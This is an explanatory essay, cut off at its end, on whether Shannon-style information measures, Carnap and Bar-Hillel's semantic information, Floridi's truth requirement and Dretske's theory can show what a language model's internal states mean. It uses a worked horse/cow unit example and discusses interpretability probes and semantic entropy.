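# Can information measures show what a model's internal states mean?

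## What it takes for a model's internal state to mean something

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps. Training adjusts these steps until the outputs are good; nobody writes them by hand. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the numbers inside the network and usually describe a pattern by what it represents, such as a city's location or fear. The evidence is mostly statistical: the pattern varies with the property closely enough to predict the property from the pattern alone.

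Is that enough for the pattern to *mean* the property? Philosophers have argued over the same question about signals and brains since the 1950s, and it now matters in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses interpretability to investigate cases in which a model has misbehaved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The same team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal states directly, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Such a monitor is reliable only if the claim about what those states mean is correct.

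One such claim comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same company, which reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its internal numbers on those stories. For each emotion, they averaged the numbers over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions, which left one "emotion vector" per word. The vectors matched the expected emotions in new messages that described frightening or happy situations without naming the feeling. The researchers also added vectors to the model's internal state while it processed descriptions of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the model's preference for an activity by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale,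 which is used for chess ratings, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the predictive half of this work without a language model. He used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which other words each word tends to appear near. By averaging these vectors over each story, he could tell twelve emotions apart with scores of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though the stories were written to avoid naming the emotion. (The original stories were not public, so he used a set that another researcher generated from the same instructions.) His result does not challenge the steering experiments, but it shows that "Claude represents fear" combines several claims, and that evidence for one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

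### Vehicles, contents and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through several dozen layers of computation. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation may contain thousands of numbers, so researchers treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "direction" in that space is a particular weighted combination of the numbers. As *Represented but misread* (2026) points out for readers from psychology, researchers can record, replace and restore every activation, which nobody can do with a brain.

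Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, such as an activation or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, which determines when the representation is correct or mistaken. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the word sometimes refers to a neuron or a direction inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher of cognitive science, identifies well-known interpretability papers that switch between the two senses.

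The distinction between vehicle and content matters because a researcher can be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content. For example, a direction may be real, stable and easy to turn up or down, but represent fluffy-looking things when the researcher has labelled it "dog".

Researchers usually link a vehicle to a content with a probe, a small model they train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) divides the network at some layer into an upstream system, which turns the input into an activation, and a downstream system, which turns the activation into an output. The researcher adds the probe at that layer, where it takes in the same activation as the downstream system and outputs, say, the probability that a word is a noun. If the probe beats a stated baseline on inputs outside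 its training set, the property is decodable.

Most problems with probing arise because the network doesn't use the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists three ways a probe can score well while the network does nothing of interest with the property. The probe may detect a correlate, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech. The later layers may not use the property. A flexible enough probe can also get high accuracy from noise.

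Harding observes that people in machine learning often call any intermediate activation a "representation", and none of this matters for that usage. Every network then represents its input by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. But people who say that a model represents fear, truth or the user's age mean to make a claim that could turn out to be false.

### Four claims behind one word

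Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, are a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists who set out to sort what their fields mean by "representation". They ended up with three levels. With a claim about meaning added at the end, the list runs in rising order of what a researcher has to show:

1. The state carries information about the property. It varies with the property, and the link is not a fluke of the data. Baker and colleagues call this level "Representations as Information". It lets in a great deal: a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is.
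2. The information is in a usable form. At this level, "Representations as Usable", the information has to bear on the system's goals, or sit in a format that some plausible reader could extract, or both.
3. The network uses the information. At the level of "Representations as Used", the state has to make a difference to what happens downstream.
4. The state means the property. The property is its content, so the state is mistaken when it occurs and the property is absent.

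The output of the retina shows why format belongs on the list. It carries all the visual information a person has about which object is in view, but only a complicated decoder could identify the object directly from it. The visual system needs several further stages to put that information into a form that a simple weighted sum can read. Information can also be in a readable format without being relevant. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a readable form even though the texture has no bearing on finding the cheese.

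A system can also contain information that it could use but doesn't. When someone watches a field of drifting dots and judges their overall direction, many neurons carry information about the motion of single dots or clusters, but perhaps only some of those neurons affect the judgement. Neuroscientists say that one brain area, MT, represents motion because interventions there change a monkey's decisions. Language models show the same gap between usable and used information. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a word's parent category could often be read from the activations of Qwen3 14B with reasonable accuracy, but the directions it identified only weakly controlled the model's word predictions.

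We can know that a system uses an internal state without knowing what the state means. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to small dark moving spots and causes the frog to snap at prey. They still disagree about whether the response means "frog food" or "small moving object".

Baker and colleagues would object to treating the higher of their levels as better, since they think each suits a different kind of research. They also give meaning no level of its own. Still, in an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, they asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representations and at which they publish. Some placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and nobody placed it lower. The poll was small, but its result fits a familiar pattern, in which a paper's data concern decodability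 and its discussion section is about what the network knows.

### Information in bits

The exact form of the first claim on the list comes from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He granted that messages often have meaning, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." A telegraph has to work for any message the sender may pick. Its designer needs to know which messages are possible and how often each occurs, but not whether a given message announces a birth or is gibberish.

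Shannon's remark sets aside the meaning of the messages being sent. It doesn't prove that information and meaning are unrelated, though people sometimes read it that way. The signals themselves still stand for something. In Morse code, for example, a dot stands for the letter E. Probabilities explain why E has the shortest symbol, since it is the most common letter in English, but the dot stands for E because people built senders and receivers around a shared code. Neural networks don't come with a code book, so an interpretability researcher who has the statistics still needs another way to find the code.

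Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a variable $X$ whose possible values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none. The formula may look arbitrary, but Shannon showed that three modest requirements fix it, up to the choice of unit. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities. It should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. And if a choice is broken into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the parts.

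Now suppose that an observer learns the value of a second variable, $U$. For each value of $U$ some uncertainty about $X$ remains, and the average of what remains, weighted by how often each value of $U$ occurs, is the conditional entropy $H(X \mid U)$. Mutual information is the drop:

$$I(X;U) = H(X) - H(X \mid U)$$

The mutual information between $U$ and $X$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $U$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

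A small example is enough for most of the arguments below. A network receives pictures of horses and cows, some taken by day and some by night, and one of its units either fires or doesn't.

| Input | Probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Horse by day | 0.4 | fires |
| Horse by night | 0.1 | fires |
| Cow by day | 0.4 | silent |
| Cow by night | 0.1 | fires |

Before anyone looks at the unit, horse and cow are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. When the unit is silent, with probability 0.4, the animal is certainly a cow and no uncertainty remains. When the unit fires, with probability 0.6, the chance of a horse is 0.5 / 0.6, or five in six, which leaves an entropy of 0.65 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the mutual information between the unit's state and whether the animal is a horse is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits.

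That is a respectable figure, and a researcher who found it might well label the unit "horse". But the unit also carries 0.61 bits about "cow", since in this small world whatever is not a horse is a cow. It carries 0.17 bits about whether it is night, and 0.97 bits about the odd-looking property "horse, or cow at night". That is all the information there is about that property, because the unit fires exactly when it holds.

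### Why information alone leaves no room for error

If the unit fires at a cow in the dark, it is natural to say that the network mistook the cow for a horse. Mutual information can't identify that firing as a mistake, because it is an average over all cases. Night-time cows do lower the figure calculated above, which would be a full bit if the unit fired only at horses. But a state that is merely ambiguous can lower the average just as much as a state that is wrong.

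A second gap appears if the unit is wired backwards, so that it is silent wherever it used to fire and fires only at cows by day. Its mutual information with "horse" is still 0.61 bits, because the measure depends on how well the unit's states sort the cases, which swapping the states doesn't change. But if the downstream system still treats firing as the sign of a horse, the network will now be wrong about nine pictures in ten.

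Baker and colleagues make the same point with prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. A person who puts them on reaches to the left for things on the right, so their visual system seems to misrepresent where things are. Yet the wearer's internal states depend on the scene just as closely as anyone else's. If representations are understood as information, there is no difference between the wearer and someone without the glasses.

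Another example is an electric outlet that looks like a face. Suppose a brain area responds to the outlet exactly as it does to faces. Someone who relies only on information can say that the area represents "face or outlet" and is correct in both cases. By the same reasoning, the unit in the earlier example represents "horse or cow at night", and its response to a cow at night no longer counts as an error. Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem.

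Baker and colleagues can describe the outlet case as an error only once they specify a task. If the area's responses serve to identify other people, a response to an outlet fails at that task. They acknowledge that the scientist supplies the task and that their second level offers no way to settle disagreements about which task is right. At the third level, they start from an actual mistake, such as a hand closing on empty air, and look for the internal state that had the effect an object would have had. This is a better starting point, but it also requires a prior view of what the hand was supposed to do.

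### What a claim about meaning has to pass

To mean something, a state must meet three conditions that it need not meet to carry information. It must be capable of being mistaken, its content must be definite enough to exclude rival interpretations, and that content must help explain what the system does.

Williams and colleagues express the demand for definiteness as the question of what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Cells early in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Judged only by the information it carries, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture all at once. Experiments can sometimes rule out some of the candidate meanings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) considers a detector meant to register when a researcher has tampered with a model's activations. Tampering tends to make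 activations larger, so the detector might be tracking size alone. Testing it on large activations that haven't been tampered with, and on tampered ones of ordinary size, can check for this.

That works when the rival interpretations predict different responses, but the two for the horse unit predict the same response in every case. Both sides expect the unit to fire when the network is shown a cow at night. A researcher who thinks the unit means "horse" counts that firing as an error, while one who thinks it means "horse or cow at night" counts it as a success. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the same worry about a state for dogs that a horse sets off in poor light. Many philosophers answer by tying a state's content to its function, meaning what the state is there to do because of selection, learning or design.

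We attribute meaning to a model's internal states in order to explain its behavior, including its mistakes. Harding imagines BERT, an early language model, judging whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Whether or not that is correct, it is the kind of explanation people want from interpretability, and it makes sense only if an internal state can mean *verb* when the word is actually a noun. If a state meant whatever activated it, it could not misrepresent a noun as a verb, so it could not explain the error.

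Harding turns these demands into three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern bears information about the property (Information), the system uses that information to perform its task (Use), and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a definition. The horse unit meets the first criterion, with 0.61 bits of information, and an experimenter could check the second by switching the unit off. The third depends on whether the unit's content is "horse" at all, and several theories have tried to answer that from the probabilities.

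## Measuring how much a sentence says: Bar-Hillel, Carnap and Floridi

Four years after Shannon's paper, the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) made the first detailed attempt to put meaning into the mathematics of information. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, they noted that people sometimes drew conclusions about meaning from Shannon's theory, even though it left meaning out. They proposed a separate theory of how much a sentence says. Sentences are an easier case than signals because readers already understand them.

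Bar-Hillel and Carnap started from the idea that a sentence conveys information by ruling out possibilities. To count the possibilities, they needed a language with a fixed set of basic facts. A state description is a sentence that settles all of those facts, so it describes one complete way things could be.

Suppose the language covers three yes-or-no facts: Anna is at home (A), Ben is at home (B) and Carla is at home (C). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions, and for now each gets a weight of 1/8. The logical probability of a sentence $s$, written $p(s)$, is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define two measures from it:

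$$\text{cont}(s) = 1 - p(s) \qquad\qquad \text{inf}(s) = -\log_2 p(s)$$

Cont is the weighted share of possibilities that the sentence rules out, and inf expresses the same fact in bits.

| Sentence | True in | p | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| A or B | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| A and B and C | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 3 |
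| A or not A | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and not A | 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

There are two measures because no single one fits every intuition about amounts of information. Suppose someone learns that Anna is at home and then that Ben is. The two facts are unrelated, so it seems that each should add the same amount. With inf, each adds 1 bit. With cont, the first sentence adds 0.5 but the second adds only 0.25, because the first has already ruled out half of what the second rules out. Yet it also seems right that a sentence adds less when part of what it says is already known. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have at least two notions of amount in mind.

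Averaging inf over a set of alternatives gives a formula with the same form as Shannon's entropy, but with logical probabilities in place of observed frequencies. Carnap and Bar-Hillel use it to evaluate an intelligence test. Before the test, Jones is bright with probability 1/4, average with probability 1/2 and dull with probability 1/4, so finding out which would supply 1.5 bits on average. The test is imprecise, and they calculate that its result will supply only 0.25 bits, the counterpart of mutual information. But to calculate this, they first had to specify what each sentence about Jones means.

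### Why a contradiction scores highest

The last two rows of the table troubled many readers. A logical truth such as "Anna is at home or she isn't" rules nothing out, so it carries no information. The same goes for every truth of mathematics, which is harder to accept. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that "17 × 19 = 323" scores zero. They were describing an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics, much as physicists describe ideal gases, and they granted that a real person might learn a good deal from the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) discusses the awkward consequence that valid reasoning seems never to tell anyone anything, since any valid argument can be rewritten as a logical truth of the form "if these premises, then this conclusion".

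A contradiction has the opposite problem, because it gets the highest possible score, 1 for cont and infinity for inf. Both measures give higher scores to sentences that rule out more possibilities. "Anna, Ben and Carla are all at home" rules out seven of the eight possibilities, and adding "and Carla isn't" rules out the eighth. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, writing that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true." They were measuring how much a sentence asserts, and a false sentence can assert a lot.

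In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi objects that on Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon". He thinks the mistake was to leave truth out. In a companion paper, *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (2005), he defines information as data that are well-formed, meaningful and truthful. On this definition, false information is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. Floridi shares the requirement of truth with Fred Dretske, who had tried to explain meaning by starting from signals instead of sentences.

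Floridi's own measure compares a sentence with the actual situation. Its discrepancy, written $\vartheta$, is 0 for a complete and accurate description. For a true but vague sentence, $\vartheta$ is the fraction of possible situations that fit it. For a false one it is minus the fraction of its parts that are wrong. Informativeness is then

$$\iota(s) = 1 - \vartheta(s)^2$$

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla are all at home. "A and B and C" has a discrepancy of 0 and scores 1. "A or B" fits six of the eight possible situations, so its discrepancy is 0.75 and its score is 0.44. "A or not A" fits all eight and scores 0. Floridi requires every contradiction to have a discrepancy of −1, so contradictions also score 0, which removes the paradox.

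But it disappears by stipulation. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, applied Floridi's formula for false sentences to contradictions and got a different answer. One of the two parts of "A and not A" is true, so the formula gives a discrepancy of −0.5 and a score of 0.75. Floridi can reply that he never meant the formula to cover contradictions, but that reply doesn't work for Coghill's other case, "Nobody is at home", which is false but could have been true. The sentence is wrong about all three people, so it gets a discrepancy of −1 and a score of 0, which Floridi's own conditions allow only for contradictions.

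Coghill's replacement measure also has an odd result, since it gives the complete true description and its negation the same top score. He defends this with the puzzle of the two guards, one who always lies and one who never does. If you know which guard is the liar, he argues, you can learn just as much from either. That is true, but only because you already know which guard lies, and you can't get that from the sentence itself.

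### Does information have to be true?

Floridi's main argument for requiring information to be true is a test of whether a phrase splits into two claims. A "male policeman" is male and is a policeman, so that phrase splits. Floridi holds that "false information" doesn't split, just as "false policeman" doesn't, so that it would be a mistake to call "the earth has two moons" both false and information about the earth's moons.

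Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, ask why "false information" should work like "false policeman" rather than like "false proposition" or "false testimony", which pass the splitting test. Anyone who thinks that false information exists will say that "false information" passes it too. Lundgren adds ordinary cases. When two witnesses contradict each other, the jury has to decide which of them gave false information. On Floridi's view, the jury doesn't yet know which witness gave any information. Likewise, a weather forecast would become information only if it turned out to be true.

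Lundgren also builds a version of the liar paradox from the sentence "This is not semantic information." If the sentence is true, it meets Floridi's conditions for semantic information, which makes it false. If it is false, it fails his requirement that information be true, so it isn't semantic information, which makes it true. Defenders of that requirement can look for a way out, as philosophers do with the original liar paradox, but a definition that doesn't require truth avoids the problem.

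Floridi's second argument is that if falsehoods counted as information, denying what a database contains could never reduce the information in it, and the only way to lose information would be to damage or delete the data. *Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis* argues that this works only if amounts of information can be negative, and that they cannot be.

*Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (Medeiros, 2026) points to a tension within the theory. In the example above, "A and B and not C" is false, but only one of its three parts is wrong, so Floridi's formula gives it 0.89, about twice the score of the true sentence "A or B". Yet under the truth requirement, the sentence with the higher score isn't information. Floridi usually answers that a false statement helps us only through the true statements it contains or implies. Medeiros doubts that this works for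 scientific models. The ideal gas law is false of every real gas, and he sees no true part to separate from the rest. This may go too far, since "the pressure will be within one percent of the model's prediction" is true of many gases, although that is a new statement that someone has to work out and check.

The critics have the stronger case, though much of the dispute is about how to use the word "information". Floridi agrees that false sentences have meaning, which he calls "semantic content", but he reserves "information" for content that is true. The truth requirement doesn't help explain how a network's state could misrepresent something, because it only separates true contents from false ones and so assumes that the state already has content.

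### Where the meaning comes from

Floridi acknowledges that his definition applies only to data that already have a meaning, so he sets aside the question of how they get one, which he calls "one of the hardest problems in semantics". Scarantino and Piccinini make a similar admission about signals that work by convention. Three rings of a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even when a distracted driver rings them on an empty one. Information of this kind can therefore be false, but it presupposes content and so can't explain it.

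Medeiros illustrates this point with the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in an unknown script. Its symbols cluster and repeat much as those of a real language do, but nobody has managed to read it. He argues that without the rules of the script, we can't tell whether the data are well-formed, let alone what they mean. Activations raise the same difficulty because they also come without a code book.

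Carnap and Bar-Hillel state that their theory presupposes a language. Suppose that the firing of the unit from the previous section, which fires at horses and at cows by night, works like a sentence, and take the frequencies of the pictures as the weights. If the sentence means "horse", its probability is 0.5 and it carries 1 bit. If it means "horse or cow at night", its probability is 0.6 and it carries 0.74 bits. The theory gives a number for either interpretation but no reason to prefer one.

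They did suggest a way to handle things that aren't sentences. We can talk about the information in the sentence "These sound waves have been transmitted" instead of the information in the sound waves themselves. For the unit, the sentence would be "The unit fired." It also carries 0.74 bits, but it is about the unit and doesn't mention animals.

We also can't work out what a sentence means from how much information it carries, because sentences that contradict each other can have the same score. "Anna and Ben are at home" and "Anna and Ben are both out" each carry 2 bits. To tell them apart, we need to know which possibilities each one excludes, and for that we have to understand the sentences.

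### The choice of language and weights

Even when everyone understands a sentence, the amount of information it carries depends on choices made beforehand, including the choice of language. If a language divides the weather into "warm" and "not warm" and gives them equal weight, "It is warm" carries 1 bit. If the language has "warm", "temperate" and "cold", equally weighted, the same sentence carries 1.58 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel knew that some vocabularies suit a place better than others. They imagine a New Yorker who finds those three words useful but then moves to San Francisco, where nearly every day is temperate, and they advise redrawing the boundaries between the words.

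The other choice is how to weight the state descriptions. Carnap and Bar-Hillel use a census of three people, each of whom is male or female and young or old, which makes 64 state descriptions. If all 64 get equal weight, the sentence that the first two people are both male has probability 1/4 and carries 2 bits.

Equal weights make it impossible to learn from experience, even though they look neutral. Finding out that the first two people are male doesn't change the probability that the third is male. Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore try another weighting. They sort the state descriptions into 20 groups by how many people of each kind there are, and give every group the same total weight. This favors populations whose members are alike. The probability of the same sentence rises to 0.3, and its information falls to 1.74 bits.

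### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, a method for detecting language models' made-up answers that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, depends on a similar choice. If a model is asked the same question ten times, its answers will vary, sometimes only in wording and sometimes because the model is guessing. Semantic entropy is meant to count only the second kind of variation, so it groups the answers by meaning and then computes Shannon's entropy over the groups.

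Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. If we count every wording as a separate outcome, the entropy is 1.85 bits, which suggests that the model is very unsure. If we group the answers by meaning, nine are Paris and one is Lyon, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits.

A second language model groups the answers. It takes the question and two answers, and puts the answers in the same group if each follows from the other. This model may be a small one trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled, or a general-purpose one that gets the question in a prompt.

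So the entropy formula doesn't take meaning into account, and a different judge can change the result. Suppose a model is asked when someone was born and answers "1932" five times and "March 1932" five times. "March 1932" implies "1932", but "1932" doesn't imply "March 1932". A strict judge therefore puts the answers in two groups, which gives 1 bit of entropy, while a more relaxed judge puts them in one group because they don't conflict, which gives zero. Neither figure shows whether the date is right, and a model that repeats the same mistake ten times also scores zero.

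Floridi wrote in 2004 that the closer a theory comes to comparing messages by what they mean, the more it has to rely on an intelligent receiver who can interpret them. Semantic entropy can use a language model as that receiver because the answers are in ordinary language, and people have already labelled many sentence pairs to train it on. Nobody could label pairs of raw activations in the same way without first knowing what the activations mean.

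## Dretske's theory: meaning as information carried with certainty

Carnap and Bar-Hillel started from sentences that somebody already understood. The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to do without such sentences in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He wanted to explain how purely physical things such as brains come to have states with meaning, so he couldn't assume a mind that interprets those states. He began with tracks in snow, fingerprints and gauge pointers, which carry information whether or not anyone reads them. Dretske (1983) describes information as the raw material from which minds were made in his summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*.

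### What a single signal carries

Shannon's quantities are averages over everything a source might send. Dretske pointed out that we can average how much information messages carry, but not what they are about. There is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. So he used Shannon's conditional probabilities to define what an individual signal carries. A signal $r$ carries the information that some object is $F$ when

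$$P(F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(F \mid k) < 1$$

Here $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if its reading makes that certain. Background knowledge can add to the information a signal carries. If a chess player already knows that the opponent's knight is on one of two squares, a signal that it is not on the first also carries the information that it is on the second.

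The probabilities must come from a lawful connection. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about a room next door that happens to be equally warm, because a change next door would not alter the reading. So frequencies counted in a data set cannot, on their own, establish what information a signal carries in Dretske's sense.

Suppose the probabilities for the horse unit, which also fires at cows at night, are lawful. When the unit fires, the probability of a horse is only 5/6, so the firing doesn't carry the information "horse", even when the picture shows a horse in daylight. The firing does carry the information "horse or cow at night", because the probability of that rises from 0.6 to 1. A fact with probability 1 is true, so the unit can never be wrong about it.

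If the receiver already knows that it is day, the firing does carry "horse". During the day the unit fires only at horses, so its firing raises the probability of a horse from 1/2 to 1.

### Why Dretske required certainty

Dretske required a probability of 1 mainly because he thought information should survive being passed along. He called this the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Suppose the required probability were only 0.9, and each link in a two-link chain reached 0.91. The probability of A given C could be as low as 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. That is below 0.9, so C would not carry the information that A, even though each link met the requirement.

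The same arithmetic causes trouble when facts are combined. A signal might make "red" 0.91 probable and "round" 0.91 probable, but "red and round" only 0.83 probable. It would carry each piece of information without carrying the two together. Dretske also wanted information to be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know it is red before looking. Dretske saw no principled way to set a threshold above 94 percent but short of certainty.

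The philosopher of science Suppes replied in *Probability and information* that this standard rules out most of what scientists call information. Every Geiger counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, yet it would be absurd to say that an experiment with one conveyed no information. He thought we should expect information to decay as people copy it, and he saw nothing odd in a combination of claims being less certain than each claim alone. These are good replies to the chain and combination arguments, but they don't explain how someone could *know* the color of the ball.

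Dretske defended his theory by arguing that we always hold some conditions fixed. A voltmeter's spring could break, but engineers ignore that possibility when they work out what a reading indicates. He compared this to calling a refrigerator empty even though it contains air. He called these fixed conditions "channel conditions" and admitted that choosing them is partly pragmatic. Under this account, the horse unit's firing carries the information "horse" if daylight is a channel condition, but not if the light can vary.

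### From many facts to one content

A signal usually carries far more information than we would call its meaning. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. Yet a person can believe that the bell is ringing without believing anything about a button.

Dretske therefore took a signal's content to be the most specific fact it carries. Cohen's *Information and Content* gives the rule that a signal has $p$ as its content if it carries the information that $p$ and carries no other information that in turn carries $p$. A state that carries "square" also carries "rectangle", but since "square" in turn carries "rectangle", only "square" can be the content.

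Dretske said that a signal carries its most specific information in digital form. A photograph of an apple carries the information that the object is an apple, along with its color, its size and the orange beside it. The belief "that is an apple" leaves out the color, the size and the orange. He thought that acquiring a concept consists largely of learning to discard information in this way, just as a program that recognizes the letter A has to ignore the letter's size and slant.

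None of this allows for error, since a signal can carry only true information. Dretske's solution was a learning period, during which a teacher makes sure that someone learning a concept has good conditions and clear examples. The information that the learner's new internal state carries during this period becomes its content. Adams explains in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* that the state keeps that content afterwards, even when something else triggers it.

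Suppose the horse unit developed during training on daylight pictures only. Throughout training, it fired only at horses, so it came to mean "horse". When it later fires at a cow in the dark, it misrepresents the cow as a horse, which is the result Dretske wanted.

### The disjunction problem

The best-known objection is the disjunction problem, familiar from the outlet that looks like a face. (A disjunction is an "or" statement.) Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, whose title refers to the university where Dretske taught, turned it against theories like Dretske's. Applied to the unit, the argument runs:

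1. A state means the most specific thing that its occurrence makes certain.
2. The unit's firing makes "horse or cow at night" certain, but not "horse".
3. So the firing means "horse or cow at night", and it is correct when a cow at night sets it off.

The same argument applies to things other than horses. Anything else that triggers a state can be added to what the state means, so no state ever misrepresents anything.

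The learning period is a way to reject the first premise, because only occurrences during training count. Fodor replied that if a cow at night had turned up just before training ended, the unit would have fired. Dretske can't dismiss this case as hypothetical, because he requires lawful connections, and those cover cases that could have arisen but didn't. The unit could therefore have learned "horse or cow at night" just as well as "horse". The teacher's intention to teach "horse" can't settle which one it learned, because an intention already has content, and content is what the theory is supposed to explain.

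Critics also doubted that learning stops at a clear moment. This matters less for a neural network than for a child, since a training run has a last step, although developers often train a model further. Cohen adds that some states may be innate and so have no learning period. A child can also learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures, yet the word still means aardvarks, not pictures of them. By 1988 Dretske had dropped the learning period and turned to a state's function.

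Another reply is that a state means whatever it occurs with under good conditions, which for the unit would be daylight. Cohen objects that we can't say which conditions are good until we know what the state means. Looking through a microscope is a bad way to find an aardvark but the only way to find a paramecium. Likewise, darkness is a bad condition if the unit's job is to detect horses, but not if its job is to detect horses and nocturnal cows.

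Some unusual triggers don't involve a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. No dog is present, but the person hasn't made a mistake. A theory has to keep the question out of the thought's content without treating every thought of an absent dog as an error.

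### The links in the causal chain

A horse can affect the unit only through a pattern of pixels. If the unit's firing makes it certain that a horse is there, it also makes it certain that one of the horse's possible images is there. Why, then, should the unit mean the horse and not the image? The same question arises in animals for the retina, the optic nerve and every later stage.

Roche and Sober prove a general version of this in *Disjunction and Distality*. In any chain where each cause affects later stages only through the next link, a state that makes the distant object certain also makes the nearer cause certain. A rule that assigns the state every content it makes certain therefore can't select only the object.

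Dretske replied that we can usually perceive an object in many ways. A horse looks different from the front and from the side, so a state can make it certain that a horse is present without making it certain which image the horse produced. This rules out each particular image as the state's content. But the state still makes it certain that *one of* those images occurred. The reply therefore faces the disjunction problem again, because it works only if we already have a reason to exclude contents of the form "this image or that one or the next".

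The difficulty is especially serious in a neural network, because the network calculates the unit's state from the pixels. When the unit fires, the picture is guaranteed to be one of the pixel patterns that make it fire, whatever was in front of the camera.

Philosophers are still working on this problem. Schulte proposed in 2018 that a perceptual state can be about a distant object only if a constancy mechanism produced it. Constancy mechanisms make a plate look round, for example, even when we see it at an angle. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that this proposal narrows an idea Dretske had in 1986, and that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it.

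### Properties that never come apart, and things that don't exist

Dretske can say that a state carries the information "ball" and not "plastic" even if every ball in the room happens to be plastic, because no law connects the two. But he can't separate properties that must occur together, as in the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. Anything that makes one certain makes the other certain, so no state can mean "rabbit" without also meaning "undetached rabbit part", even though the two phrases have different meanings.

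Dretske accepted that a state can't have one such content without the other. Cohen shows that Dretske's rule has a worse consequence, which is that the state has neither content. "Rabbit" carries the information "undetached rabbit part", and the reverse is also true, so neither is the most specific fact. Dretske could change the rule to ignore facts that imply each other, but then the state would again mean both.

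Things that don't exist raise a different problem. A signal can carry the information that a unicorn is present only if a unicorn is present. There are no unicorns, so no signal has ever carried that information, but people can still think about unicorns. The most promising reply is that a state could represent a unicorn by combining states for "horse" and "horn", each of which gets its content from real examples. This seems plausible for unicorns, but it requires an account of how the parts combine, and the theory would then explain only simple contents.

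### Fodor's alternative: asymmetric dependence

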